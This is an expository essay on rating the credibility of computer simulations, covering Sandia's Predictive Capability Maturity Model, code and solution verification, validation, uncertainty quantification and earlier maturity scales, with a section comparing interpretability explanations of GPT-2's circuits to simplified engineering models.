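# Maturity scoring of simulation credibility, from Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model to interpretability claims

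## What a credibility rating has to tell a decision maker

In computational engineering, credibility assessment means judging how far to rely on a computer simulation for a particular decision. It matters most when nobody can test the real system under the conditions relevant to the decision. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) gives nuclear power plants, underground stores of nuclear waste and nuclear weapons as examples. Engineers in these fields often record the judgement as a graded rating. An assessor rates each part of the work behind a simulation on a short scale, from trust in the analyst alone to formal checks by outsiders. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks now also make claims that someone may want to act on, and those claims raise the same question of how much they have been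 checked.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, designs and assesses safing systems, the parts that must keep a nuclear weapon's firing system inert in an accident such as a truck or aircraft fire. Sandia cannot burn finished weapons in every combination of fuel, wind and wreckage, so its engineers compute how hot the parts would get. The decision maker receives a number, such as a peak of 700 °C in a component that fails at 900 °C. Engineers call this output, on which the decision depends, the system response quantity. Getting from the fire to that number takes several steps, and error can enter at each one.

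### From the fire to the number

Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish three things that people loosely call "the model". The conceptual model specifies the system, its surroundings, the phenomena that matter and the simplifying assumptions. The mathematical model expresses these as equations. The computational model is a program that solves a discretized form of those equations. An analyst runs it on a set of inputs to get a number.

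A Sandia fire study shows what happens at each link. In *Application of a Pragmatic Interval-Based “Real Space” Approach to Fire-Model Validation*, Romero, Luketa and Sherman compared the laboratory's fire code, FUEGO, with measurements on a steel cone that stood in for a weapon near a pool of burning fuel. FUEGO could not yet model the start-up and growth of a pool fire realistically, so the team left that phase out and compared only steady temperatures. They judged this acceptable because the dangerous events inside a weapon take tens of minutes to develop and depend little on the first flare-up. The choice of turbulence model was harder to settle, so they ran two formulations, one of which can produce larger and hotter fires because an extra term increases mixing and therefore combustion. In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific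 computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) call the doubt that comes from such choices model form uncertainty.

Next, someone has to program the equations, which can introduce mistakes. Code verification checks that the software correctly implements its mathematical model and algorithms. The usual method is to run the code on a problem with a known exact answer and see whether the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts as the mesh gets finer. No exact answer exists for a real fire, so the test problems are simpler, such as heat passing through a flat slab. Passing these tests does not rule out bugs in features they don't cover. Roy and Oberkampf point out that the effect of coding mistakes is extremely hard to estimate because people generally fix the ones they know about.

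Even a correct code gives an approximate answer. FUEGO divides space into cells, follows radiation along a limited number of directions, and stops iterating once the remaining error falls below a set tolerance. Solution verification means estimating the numerical and human error in a particular result. To estimate the numerical error, analysts often solve the same problem on two meshes and extrapolate. If the error falls with the square of the cell size, halving the cell size cuts the error to a quarter. If the coarse mesh then gives 812 °C and the fine one gives 803 °C, extrapolation gives a value near 800 °C, which leaves an error of about 3 °C in the finer run.

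In the cone study, this work failed for lack of computing power. The medium-mesh simulations took several weeks on 512 processors, and the finer run planned as a check never finished. The team relied instead on an earlier study in which a similar mesh had seemed good enough. Oberkampf and colleagues' scheme puts human error under the same heading. An analysis with hundreds of materials and thousands of welds gives even careful people many chances to type a wrong value.

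The next step is validation, which measures how well a model agrees with the system it represents, for an intended use. Romero and colleagues had thermocouples at twelve heights inside the cone and used eight of the measuring points, four on the upper section and four on the lower. One uncertainty in the experiment was the black paint's emissivity (the efficiency with which a surface radiates and absorbs heat). Its nominal value was 0.86, but nobody knew how the heat of the fire affected it, so one simulation repeated the hot case with 0.96. FUEGO passed the test, which the team described as necessary but not enough to fully confirm the code's predictive ability, even for the conditions of that experiment.

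Validation comes after verification because numerical errors and modeling errors can cancel. Suppose a coarse mesh makes the computed cone 40 °C too cool and a poor soot model makes it 40 °C too hot. The result matches the thermocouples, but this doesn't show that the model can predict the next fire, where the two errors may not cancel.

Engineers also disagree about how much the word "validation" should cover. Romero and colleagues include the verdict that a model is good enough for its purpose, while Oberkampf and colleagues use the word only for assessing a model's accuracy. The narrower sense is more useful for designing a rating, because a thorough validation can then find that the model is poor.

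A separate effects test isolates one phenomenon. For example, a technician heats a sample of insulating foam and measures how well it conducts heat. In an integral effects test, several phenomena act together, as combustion, wind, radiation and convection did around the steel cone. Integral tests come closer to the accident, but when the model disagrees with one, the cause is hard to trace. To decide which experiments to pay for, a team can draw up a Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT), which lists what the model must capture for a given use and ranks the entries by importance. For a weapon in a fire, radiation from soot would probably rank near the top and the fire's first minute near the bottom. For the cone study, Sandia's fire experts agreed on a related list of the six largest sources of uncertainty in the fire model, including the heat released by the fuel, the turbulence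 formulation and the rate at which moving gas heats a surface.

### How sure is the number?

Uncertainty quantification means identifying the sources of uncertainty and computing their effect on the result. Romero and colleagues could run only five or six simulations, too few to sample their six sources at random. They used 32 earlier simulations of truck and aircraft fires to work out which combinations of values would heat the object most and least, then ran those combinations.

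Such a calculation mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from real variation, such as differences in how well batches of insulation conduct heat. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. In the cone study, for example, the experts placed the convection coefficient anywhere between half and twice its calculated value. More experiments can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they only improve the description of aleatory uncertainty. Roy and Oberkampf add that the classification depends on the question. Uncertainty about the length of one specific part is epistemic, because the length is fixed but nobody has measured it yet. Uncertainty about the length of any part off the production line is aleatory, because the length varies from part to part.

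A smaller problem that Sandia set as a public challenge puts figures on all this. Dowding, Pilch and Hills (2007), in *Formulation of the thermal problem*, supplied a simple model of heat conduction through a slab, several sets of experiments, and a regulatory requirement that the surface stay below a temperature limit with a stated probability. Liu, Bayarri and colleagues (2006), in *A Bayesian Analysis of the Thermal Challenge Problem*, worked through it. At the heated surface the model is

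T(t) = T₀ + (qL/κ) · [ κt/(ρL²) + 1/3 − (2/π²) · Σ (1/n²) · exp(−n²π²κt/(ρL²)) ], with n running from 1 to 6,

where T₀ is the starting temperature of 25 °C, q the heat flux, L the thickness, κ the thermal conductivity and ρ the heat capacity per unit of volume. The exact solution has infinitely many terms in the sum. By 1,000 seconds the ones dropped here are vanishingly small, so solution verification takes a minute instead of several weeks.

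The device's chance of exceeding 900 °C at 1,000 seconds had to be below 0.01. Liu and colleagues let κ and ρ vary as they do between specimens, and the formula alone gave a chance of 0.08 with the smaller of two data sets and 0.06 with the larger. Correcting for the model's bias, which they estimated from the experiments, lowered these to 0.02 and 0.04. All four estimates exceed 0.01, so the device fails the requirement. But the corrected temperatures centre near 700 °C, and a manager who saw only that number would probably have approved the device.

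The 0.04 also needs care. The requirement applied at a heat flux of 3,500, in the problem's units, but the experiments behind the correction covered only 1,000 to 3,000, so the bias is an extrapolation. The formula treats conductivity as constant, although the measurements suggest it changes with temperature. And the corrected probability doubled when the analysts moved to the larger data set, which suggests the estimate had not stabilized.

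The figure itself shows none of this. Roy and Oberkampf warn that decision makers who do not see the total uncertainty may put the public at risk without knowing it. A credibility rating also has to assess the work that produced both the prediction and its error bar, including whether anyone checked the mesh, whether the experiments resemble the accident, and whether someone outside the project has looked at the answers. Such a rating can be high for a simulation with wide error bars and low for one that happens to be right.

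### Ranks without distances

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, note that trust can be gained or lost at any step of building and using a model, and they treat trustworthiness as a spectrum. The best-known scale of this kind, Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), rates six elements of a simulation effort from level 0 to level 3. A maturity level ranks how complete and rigorous the evidence on one element is, but does not measure accuracy.

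Such a scale is ordinal, meaning that its levels have an order but no defined distance between them. For example, a decision maker might compare three fire analyses: one in which nobody examined the numerical error, one in which the analyst glanced at results from another mesh, and one in which the team computed an error estimate and a colleague checked it. Nearly everyone would rank them in the same order, but nobody could say whether the gap between the first and second is as large as the gap between the second and third, because rigour has no unit of measurement.

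Maturity scores record only an order, so a comparison of averages can depend on the numbers chosen to label the levels. Suppose project A scores 1 and 1 on two elements, and project B scores 0 and 2. Their averages tie. If the levels were labelled 0, 1 and 5 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the same evidence would put B ahead by 2.5 to 1. With 0, 4 and 5, A would lead by 4 to 2.5. A statement such as "B's weakest element is below A's weakest" holds under any labels that keep the order.

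### An explanation of a neural network is also a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. In these computations, large arrays of numbers, called activations, pass from layer to layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a structure in the activations, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept and affects behaviour related to that concept. A circuit is a subset of the network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour.

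The standard worked example is a small grammar task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, does this. In their explanation, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assigned these three steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text.

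The evidence came from interventions. Ablation removes a component's activity, for instance by replacing it with an average. Activation patching replaces it with the activity from another input, here a sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" then drops, the component mattered. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's behavior, by ablating every head outside it. The circuit kept 87% of the network's average preference for the right name over the wrong one.

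The 87% score is hard to judge on its own, because a cruder circuit with fewer heads scored about as well. When the team knocked out the main heads that copy the name, backup heads took over and the preference fell by only 5%, so a circuit can be faithful and still leave out backup components. A search for difficult cases also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full network very differently. The choice of output matters too, as it does in fire modeling. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy on the task at about 80%.

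The three-step explanation is therefore a simplified model in the engineer's sense. It leaves out most of the attention heads, takes the network's other layers as given, and is based on sentences from 15 templates. A neural network is easier to experiment on than a burning truck, since anyone with a copy can run it again, but nobody can test every possible input. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic methods are most needed for verifying that a capability is absent, finding intentions that a model's outputs don't reveal, and providing safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. A developer who released a system based on such an explanation would be relying on the simplified model in untested conditions.

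Wang and colleagues tried a small extrapolation of this sort. If the network works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They added a sentence in which Mary had a good day, and the share of cases where the network rated the wrong name as more likely rose from 0.7% to 23%. The explanation had correctly predicted a weakness, but on the new sentences some heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern the original analysis did not cover.

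## Rating scales for software, technology and simulation, 1987 to 2006

Graded ratings came to simulation from software management and equipment purchasing. In 1987 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, began the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) to improve software quality. The CMM rates how an organisation works, on the theory that a good process tends to produce good programs. Its five levels range from one where success depends on individual effort to one where the organisation measures its process and uses the measurements to improve it.

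The successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), covers engineering, process management, project management and support. Its engineering part includes verification and validation as software engineers define them. Verification ensures that work meets its specified requirements, and validation demonstrates that a product fulfils its intended use in its intended environment. A fire simulation code can meet its specification without anyone estimating the error from the mesh if the specification doesn't mention such an estimate. Oberkampf and colleagues report that these definitions were of little use in simulation, so the Defense Department and the engineering societies wrote their own.

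NASA pioneered Technology Readiness Levels in the late 1980s to lower the risk of buying advanced equipment. The nine levels rate a product by where it has worked so far. At level 1, researchers have reported the basic principles. At level 4, the components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at level 9, the finished system has completed real missions.

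Technology readiness levels suit a heat shield better than a simulation. Engineers may have used a fire simulation code for years, which would put it near level 9 as software, yet they may next use it to predict an accident unlike any it has modeled. Oberkampf and colleagues cite two attempts to adapt the levels, one for off-the-shelf software and one for simulation codes. In both cases, the researchers concluded that the levels would need significant changes first.

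### Ladders for simulation

In 2003, Scott Harmon, a consultant, and Simone Youngblood of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a scale specifically for simulation. They rated the validation process, which they saw as producing information about whether a simulation is accurate and adequate. An assessor looks at five inputs: the conceptual model, the verification results, the criteria for success, the simulation's output, and the referent, which is what the output is compared with. Under Defense Department rules, the referent could be another computer code or an expert's opinion, while the engineering societies accepted only experimental measurements.

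Each input gets one of six levels. The lowest means nobody has any idea of the maturity, and the second is "It works, trust me." The next three mean that the simulation represents the right things, then that it represents them completely enough, then that it represents them accurately enough. The highest means the assessor is confident that the simulation is valid.

Robert Logan and Cynthia Nitta, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed a verification meter and a validation meter. The verification meter starts with "It has a name," then "It has a new name." Higher levels include a user's manual, version control, completion of 90% of a set of verification tests, and verification of 90% of the material models, and the top level is a fully verified code. The validation meter starts with a code that completes its first time step. Higher levels include running to completion, blind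 trust in the result, calibration to experiments, and validated models of components and whole systems, and the top level is negligible model uncertainty. Oberkampf and colleagues call these ten-point scales, although they list 11 levels for one and 12 for the other.

Logan and Nitta did not expect anyone to reach the top of the scale. Their later paper *Verification & Validation* (2004), which rates levels as fractions from 0 to 1, calls it essentially impossible to fully verify a code or validate a model. They give the example of a program that correctly adds 2 and 2 when the real problem calls for multiplication. The program passes verification and should fail validation, but 2 × 2 is also 4, so a comparison at that one point would miss the error.

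A single scale also ranks different qualities in one order, so a code with thorough convergence tests but no user's manual has no obvious place on the verification meter.

Martin Pilch and four colleagues at Sandia avoided this problem in 2004 by using a table. Its nine rows list the tasks in a calculation for the nuclear stockpile, from the request for service, through project and technical planning, to solution verification, uncertainty quantification, acceptance and archiving. Its four columns are degrees of formality. The least formal suits research, and the next suits weapon design. The upper two are for qualification, the formal acceptance of a component for use. In one, simulation supports the case for the component, and in the other the case rests heavily on simulation. Each cell lists what a team should have achieved for that task at that degree of formality. The table can therefore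 show that a team was formal about planning but casual about numerical error.

### Process, result and adequacy

The Sandia authors tried to use the earlier approaches before proposing their own. They concluded that the main problem was interpretability, since readers could not tell what a score meant or how to use it. They traced this to the unsettled question of whether a score described the quality of the process or of the result.

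A manager cannot tell from a low reading on the validation meter alone whether a model was tested and found poor or was never tested. Suppose a team compares its fire model with careful tests of components and complete systems, and finds errors of 150 °C where the project can tolerate 50 °C. Logan and Nitta used "validated" in the wide sense that includes fitness for purpose, so the team cannot claim the rungs for validated components or validated systems, however good its experiments were. A team that ran no experiments would also get a low reading.

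Logan and Nitta (2003), in *Verification & Validation*, partly remedied this problem by reporting a qualitative level alongside a separate quantitative statement of the model's accuracy, with uncertainty bands. A manager who received both could tell the two teams apart, so the criticism applies mainly to the meter read on its own.

Harmon and Youngblood's scale also mixed the maturity a team had achieved with whether that maturity was adequate for a particular use. Suppose a simulation predicts a peak temperature of 700 ± 50 °C in a component that fails at 900 °C. On this scale, its representations count as accurate enough. If the designers switch to a component that fails at 730 °C, the simulation is no longer accurate enough and its rating falls, although the model and the evidence have not changed.

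Oberkampf and colleagues give two reasons for keeping adequacy out of the rating. First, the project decides whether a prediction is accurate enough, and that decision does not describe the simulation's capability. Second, accuracy requirements change with the budget, the schedule, the consequences of failure and the caution of whoever decides. A project can even make an inadequate prediction adequate by restricting its use to conditions where the error is small enough. Of the four simulation scales they compared, only the one in NASA's 2006 interim standard left adequacy out, which they called a major step forward.

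In *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, Blattnig, Green and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center similarly argued that a scale with one project's requirements built in would do little more than provide a checklist for those requirements. They wanted ratings that meant the same thing across projects. They also rated how well a team knows an uncertainty, but not its size, because the acceptable size depends on the question.

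Keeping adequacy separate leaves the decision maker with more work. Barna Szabó, of the engineering software company ESRD, objects that standards from NASA and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers emphasise credibility, so complying with them does not establish whether predictions are reliable enough for the decision at hand. Oberkampf and colleagues concede that adequacy may be the most important issue for a decision, but they want it judged in a separate step. That seems better, because the requirement can then change without altering the record of the evidence. Not every later designer agreed, and *Model validation levels* describes a scale that combines fidelity, scope and the authority of the comparison data into one number from 0 to 9 for a given intended use.

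### Refusing a scale of risk tolerance

Pilch had proposed another basis for the levels, the risk tolerance of the person who would use the result. An early draft of the PCMM in his *Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability* (2006) had four columns running from high risk tolerance to high risk aversion. He thought such labels could help shape customers' expectations and show them how much risk they accepted at a given level of rigour. A year later Oberkampf and Trucano, with Pilch as co-author, rejected the idea.

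They objected that a risk assessment is a large task in its own right. Working out what could go wrong in a complex system, how likely it is and how bad it would be is difficult and expensive, and a rating that combined all this with the maturity of a simulation would be hard to interpret. They added that tolerance for risk varies between decision makers and is hard to quantify. Lastly, calling a risk tolerable means comparing it with an acceptable level, which brings a requirement back into the rating.

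The cost of a risk assessment is the weakest of these grounds, because a nuclear weapons project needs one anyway. The variation in risk tolerance between people is more serious, because a score based on tolerance could change without new evidence if a cautious manager replaced a bold one.

The Sandia authors looked for an alternative in research on information quality. In 1996 Richard Wang and Diane Strong had surveyed people who use and buy information about which qualities mattered to them, and sorted the answers into four groups. Intrinsic quality covers believability, accuracy, objectivity and reputation. Contextual quality covers value added, relevancy, timeliness, completeness and amount of information. The other two groups cover how clearly the information is presented and how easily people can access it. The Sandia authors had already used the presentation group, which includes interpretability,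 to criticise the earlier scales.

The maturity levels are based on the intrinsic and contextual groups. A higher level requires more and better evidence. The levels exclude documentation and traceability because these prove that evidence exists but don't measure how good it is.

They also changed the list of attributes under intrinsic quality, keeping accuracy and objectivity, adding correctness, and dropping believability and reputation. Under contextual quality, they kept completeness and amount, added level of detail, and dropped value added, relevancy and timeliness. The contextual attributes they dropped depend most on what someone wants the information for, which fits their aim of keeping adequacy out.

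### Consequence in the column headings

The published PCMM nevertheless has headings that pair each level with a kind of decision. *Verification & Validation* (Pilch, 2007), a presentation for the tyre maker Goodyear, shows the labels only partly changed. The headings in its main table refer to consequence, while the slides on individual elements still use the old risk-tolerance labels.

| Version | Lowest level | Second level | Third level | Highest level |
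|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality table, 2004 | Research and development | Weapon-design support | Qualification support | Qualification |
| Pilch, September 2006 | High risk tolerance; scoping studies | Risk tolerance; design support | Risk aversion; qualification support | High risk aversion; qualification |
| Pilch, March 2007 | Low consequence, informed by simulation; scoping or research | Low consequence, informed by simulation; design support | High consequence, informed by simulation; qualification support | High consequence, based on simulation; qualification |
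| Oberkampf and colleagues, October 2007 | Low consequence, minimal impact of simulation; scoping studies | Moderate consequence, some impact; design support | High consequence, high impact; qualification support | High consequence, decision based on simulation; qualification or certification |

The example uses barely change across the four versions, but the cells under the headings suggest that the rejection of risk tolerance went beyond the name. In the September 2006 draft, the row for solution verification starts with judgment alone, then moves to exploring how sensitive the answer is to the mesh, estimating the numerical error, and finally setting rigorous bounds on it. An assessor can score that row without knowing who will use the result or how cautious they are. Pilch had already written that the table measured the maturity of evidence and "not adequacy of results".

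The headings are harder to defend. The new wording does remove the variation between managers, because consequence depends on the system and not on who manages it. But the size of the harm is one of the quantities the paper had called difficult and costly to estimate. Each level is also described as commonly appropriate for certain systems and uses, which amounts to a default requirement for how much evidence those uses need.

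The advice can also conflict with itself, because it combines the consequence of failure with the reliance on simulation. Under this advice, level 0 is commonly appropriate for systems that rely little on simulation, and level 2 for high-consequence systems. A weapon component that engineers can test fully, and simulate only as a side check, fits both descriptions.

One of the cells also came to require a judgement of adequacy. In Pilch's drafts of September 2006 and March 2007, a team could reach the top level for solution verification by setting rigorous bounds on the numerical error, whatever its size. By October 2007 the team also had to show that the error was small. The change was reasonable, since a large numerical error spoils any comparison with an experiment, but someone still has to decide what counts as small for each use.

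Any scale of this kind has to take some account of the intended use. Blattnig and colleagues, who argued for the same separation, require coverage of more than half of the "conditions affecting critical decisions" for the third of their four levels. An assessor has to know the accident to judge which experiments are relevant to it, but the score must not include a judgement of how many relevant experiments are enough.

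By that test, most of the scoring is independent of requirements, but the headings are not. An assessor on a certification project sees a description of that project above the right-hand column before rating anything, which is a poor start for a score meant to be independent of requirements. Sandia could have moved the headings to a separate page of guidance without changing any scores. It could then have used that page to set the required evidence openly according to the risk of the decision, as medical regulators later did.

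## The 2007 Sandia model: six elements and four levels

Oberkampf and colleagues rejected two defenses of simulations that they had heard. One was that a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better. The other was that whatever a particular scientist produced could be trusted, to which they replied that no individual, however good, can handle the whole analysis of a large and dangerous system. Their table therefore gives physics only one of its six rows, and in every row "judgment only" scores 0, the lowest level.

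The descriptions are cumulative, so an element fully reaches level 2 only if it also meets everything listed for levels 0 and 1. The table below shortens the 24 descriptions and leaves out peer review, which levels 2 and 3 require for every element.

| Element and its question | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Representation and geometric fidelity:** what does the model leave out or simplify? | Judgment only; little likeness to the real system | Major components defined; much simplification | Major and some minor components well defined; limited simplification | All components as built, including gaps, material interfaces and fasteners |
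| **Physics and material model fidelity:** how fundamental are the models, and how much tuning do they need? | Judgment only; unknown models or pure curve fits; no coupling | Some physics-based models, tuned to related systems; minimal or improvised coupling | Physics-based models of all important processes; significant tuning; one-way coupling | All models physics-based; minimal tuning; two-way coupling; sound basis for extrapolation |
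| **Code verification:** do bugs, weak algorithms or poor software practice corrupt the results? | Judgment only; minimal testing; few or no software procedures | Managed software; routine tests; some comparisons with known solutions | Convergence rate measured for some algorithms; some features tested against known solutions | The same for all important algorithms and features, with rigorous known solutions |
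| **Solution verification:** do numerical or human errors corrupt the results? | Judgment only; numerical error unknown or large | Qualitative estimate of numerical effects; analysts check their own inputs and outputs | Numerical error estimated as small for some outputs; independent check of inputs and outputs | Numerical error small for all important outputs; others reproduce important runs |
| **Model validation:** how carefully has the team assessed accuracy against experiments? | Judgment only; few or no comparisons | Measured accuracy for outputs not directly relevant; experimental uncertainty large or unknown | Measured accuracy for some key outputs; experimental uncertainty well known for most separate effects tests but not for integral ones | Measured accuracy for all important outputs in relevant conditions; experimental uncertainty well known for all tests |
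| **Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis:** how thoroughly does the team trace uncertainties to the output? | Judgment only; single-valued calculations | Uncertainties computed without separating the two kinds; informal sensitivity studies; many strong assumptions | The two kinds kept apart; sensitivity measured for most parameters; calculation errors estimated; some strong assumptions | Comprehensive treatment of both kinds and of sensitivity to parameters and models; calculation errors small; no significant assumptions |

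The first two elements rate what is in the model. The other four mostly rate how thoroughly people have checked it.

### Shape and physics

For a weapon in a fire, a level 0 representation might treat the whole firing system as one lump of metal. A level 1 model gives the major components real dimensions but leaves out details such as gaps, changes of material and surface finish. A level 2 model reproduces most components, including important imperfections from assembly, wear or damage. A level 3 model includes every detail down to the scale that matters for the physics. A thin air gap can matter in a thermal model because air conducts heat far worse than metal.

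Engineers usually take an object's shape from a computer-aided design file. Oberkampf and colleagues warn that engineers have no process for verifying that the geometry loaded into a calculation is correct and consistent with the assumptions about physics. The details to keep also depend on the question. A change of material along a missile's skin matters to an analysis of vibration but may not matter to one of airflow. After an accident, the object no longer matches even a perfect design file, and its shape becomes uncertain.

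Pilch showed that structural models at Sandia grew from 200 degrees of freedom (the number of independent quantities the computer solves for) to more than 10 million in about ten years. A more detailed model takes more computing time, which makes it harder to repeat the simulation on a finer mesh. A team that raises its score on geometry can therefore make a good score on solution verification harder to reach with the same computing resources. Pilch's 2006 draft allowed for this tradeoff by letting a team reach the top level with a simpler representation if it justified the simplification against the most detailed one. The October 2007 table dropped that route, although the accompanying text limits the required detail to relevant scales. The earlier wording seems better, because a tested simplification is stronger evidence than unexamined detail.

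The second element, physics and material model fidelity, depends on how much a model relies on physical principles rather than fitting. A fully empirical model is a statistical fit to measurements, such as a curve through the temperatures recorded in earlier fires, and should not be used outside the range of those measurements. A semi-empirical model conserves mass, momentum and energy, but over large regions and with fitted coefficients. Nuclear safety engineers have used many such models, which may use a single temperature for a whole reactor compartment. Physics-based models apply the conservation laws at scales much smaller than the system.

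To move from level 0 to level 1, a team needs at least some physics in the model, though it may tune important parameters to data from closely related systems. At level 2, every important process has a physics-based model, and the team may adjust only the model's inputs. For example, it can change the foam's conductivity within reason, but it can't add 40 °C to the computed temperature to match a test. At level 3, the model needs little tuning, and any extrapolation must rest on well-understood principles. Oberkampf and colleagues want the assessor to use a PIRT here, because checking that the model covers all important processes requires a list of them.

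This element also covers coupling, the way one phenomenon affects another. In one-way coupling, the fire heats the weapon but the weapon does not change the fire. In two-way coupling, foam inside the weapon might also decompose and release gas that feeds the flames. Level 2 requires one-way coupling, and level 3 requires two-way coupling. Read literally, the level 3 requirement is too strict. A team that left out a small object's effect on a large fire would miss level 3 even if it had shown that the effect was not noticeable.

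### Tests with a known answer

Code verification starts with ordinary software management. At level 1, a team controls versions and changes, tests individual routines (unit tests), and reruns old problems to see whether a change has altered the answers (regression tests). Regression tests only compare the code's new answers with its earlier ones, so they can't detect a mistake that has been there from the start. Level 1 therefore also requires some comparisons with benchmark solutions, which are highly accurate answers obtained independently.

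Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, ranks four tests by rigour. In the least rigorous, an expert judges whether the output looks right. The second measures the error against a known answer, the third checks that the error shrinks as the mesh gets finer, and the fourth checks that it shrinks at the rate theory predicts. The fourth is the hardest to pass, so it is also the most sensitive to coding mistakes. The PCMM follows much the same order. Level 0 is expert judgment, and level 1 needs only error measures for some outputs. Level 2 requires the observed rate of convergence for some algorithms, and level 3 requires it for all important ones.

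The method of manufactured solutions gets round the lack of exact answers for realistic equations. The tester picks the answer first and then works out what problem it solves. Take steady heat conduction along a rod, where the temperature T satisfies

κ · d²T/dx² + s(x) = 0,

with κ the conductivity and s the heat supplied at each point. Choose T = 300 + 50 sin x. Its second derivative is −50 sin x, so the equation holds exactly if s = 50κ sin x. The tester gives the code this heat source and matching conditions at the ends, and the computed temperature should approach 300 + 50 sin x at the predicted rate. Nobody needs to be able to build such a rod, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

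Roy explains that using the method may require a team to modify the code to accept arbitrary sources, and that each option that changes the equations needs a new derivation. In 2004, he described problems with shock waves or material interfaces, where the solution is not smooth, as an open research issue. The method also does not generally find mistakes that only make a code slow or fragile.

Pilch gives a result for CEPTRE, a Sandia code for radiation transport. On a manufactured problem, the expected convergence rate was 3.0, and the measured rates on three kinds of mesh were 2.93, 2.89 and 2.18. The first two look right. The third could be due to a bug, a defective algorithm, a solution that is not smooth enough, or meshes too coarse for the theoretical rate to appear.

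A level 3 score also depends on what the tests cover. Pilch gave an example with ten features spread over two codes. Unit tests covered eight of the features, or 80%. Three larger verification tests used all ten, in groups of four, two and four. But an application may combine features in ways that no test does. Ten features can form 1,023 non-empty combinations, and the three tests contain 15, 3 and 15 of these, a total of 33, or about 3%. Most of the missing combinations would never matter in practice, so 3% is too harsh as a measure of quality, but it shows how little one can learn about interactions from an 80% figure. Pilch's draft required tests to cover interactions for a top-level score, while the published version asks for tests of important features and gives two-way coupling as one example.

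Even a convergence test can miss a bug. Freno, McDoniel and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Verification Techniques for Particle-in-Cell Simulations with Direct Simulation Monte Carlo Collisions*, deliberately introduced two mistakes into a Sandia program that simulates randomly colliding particles in a plasma. The first subtracted two velocities that should have been added. The test exposed this mistake because the error in the particles' motion did not shrink with refinement. The second made colliding particles swap velocities half the time and do nothing the other half. This is physically wrong, but the average change in velocity is exactly the same as in a correct collision, so the errors in position and velocity converged as they should.

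Freno and colleagues caught the second mistake with a separate test of the angles at which particles scatter. That test missed the first mistake, and only the correct code passed both tests. A team that ran only the first test could truthfully report the expected order of convergence for its collision algorithm. An assessor considering level 3 therefore needs to ask which quantities the team measured, as well as whether they converged.

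Some teams compare their code with another code, which is cheaper. Pilch uses a simple inequality to show why this is a poor substitute:

|code A − truth| ≤ |code A − code B| + |code B − truth|.

Close agreement between simulation codes A and B limits A's error only if B is already known to be accurate. If B has passed a set of verification tests, A might as well be run on the same tests.

### The same three grids, with and without the answer

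Suppose a code computes some output on three grids, halving the spacing each time, and gives 10.80, 10.20 and 10.05.

If this is a test problem with a known exact answer of 10.00, the errors are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.05. Each is a quarter of the one before. With E for the error and r for the factor between grid spacings, the observed order of accuracy is

p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln r = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

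If the algorithm should be second-order, the code has passed. This is code verification.

In a real application nobody knows the answer, so the analyst works with the differences between the results, 0.60 and 0.15. Their ratio is also 4, which again gives an order of 2. If the error falls to a quarter at each step, the drop from 10.20 to 10.05 removed three quarters of the error that the middle grid had. One quarter is left, a third of the drop. The estimated exact answer is therefore

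10.05 + (10.05 − 10.20) / (2² − 1) = 10.05 − 0.05 = 10.00,

and the finest run has an estimated error of 0.05. This is solution verification, and the method is Richardson extrapolation. With only two grids the analyst has to assume the order, whereas three grids allow a check on it.

It matters which of the two jobs a team does first. Suppose the code has a bug and the exact answer is really 9.70. The three results are the same as before, so the analyst again reports an order of 2 and an error of 0.05, but the actual error is 0.35. Had the same results come from a test problem with a known answer, the errors would have been 1.10, 0.50 and 0.35, and the observed order would have fallen from about 1.1 to 0.5. Roy says it makes no sense to do solution verification on a code with mistakes that affect this kind of error.

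According to Pilch, code verification shows convergence to the correct answer for the wrong application, while solution verification shows convergence for the intended application but not whether the answer is right. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of ice-sheet models, where a team may use manufactured solutions for code verification and a more realistic community benchmark for solution verification.

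*Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, an NPARC Alliance tutorial on a NASA website, calculates how much pressure an aircraft inlet recovers, using three grids that gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order was 1.79, against a theoretical 2, and the tutorial suggests stretched grids, shocks and turbulence modelling among the likely reasons. Extrapolation gave 0.97130. The tutorial warns that a result can converge as the grid gets finer and still differ from the true physical value.

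An extrapolated error is an estimate, and the true error is as likely to be larger as smaller. The engineer Patrick Roache proposed multiplying the estimate by a safety factor of 1.25 if three grids confirm the expected order, or 3 if there are only two grids. In the invented example, this turns 0.05 into a band of about ±0.06 with three grids, or ±0.15 with two. In the inlet study, the band was about 0.1%.

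Some analysts skip this and report the difference between the solutions on two grids as if it were the error. According to Roy, a 5% difference can mean an error of 0.71% for a third-order method when the grid spacing is halved, or 9.1% for a first-order method when the spacing differs by a factor of 1.5.

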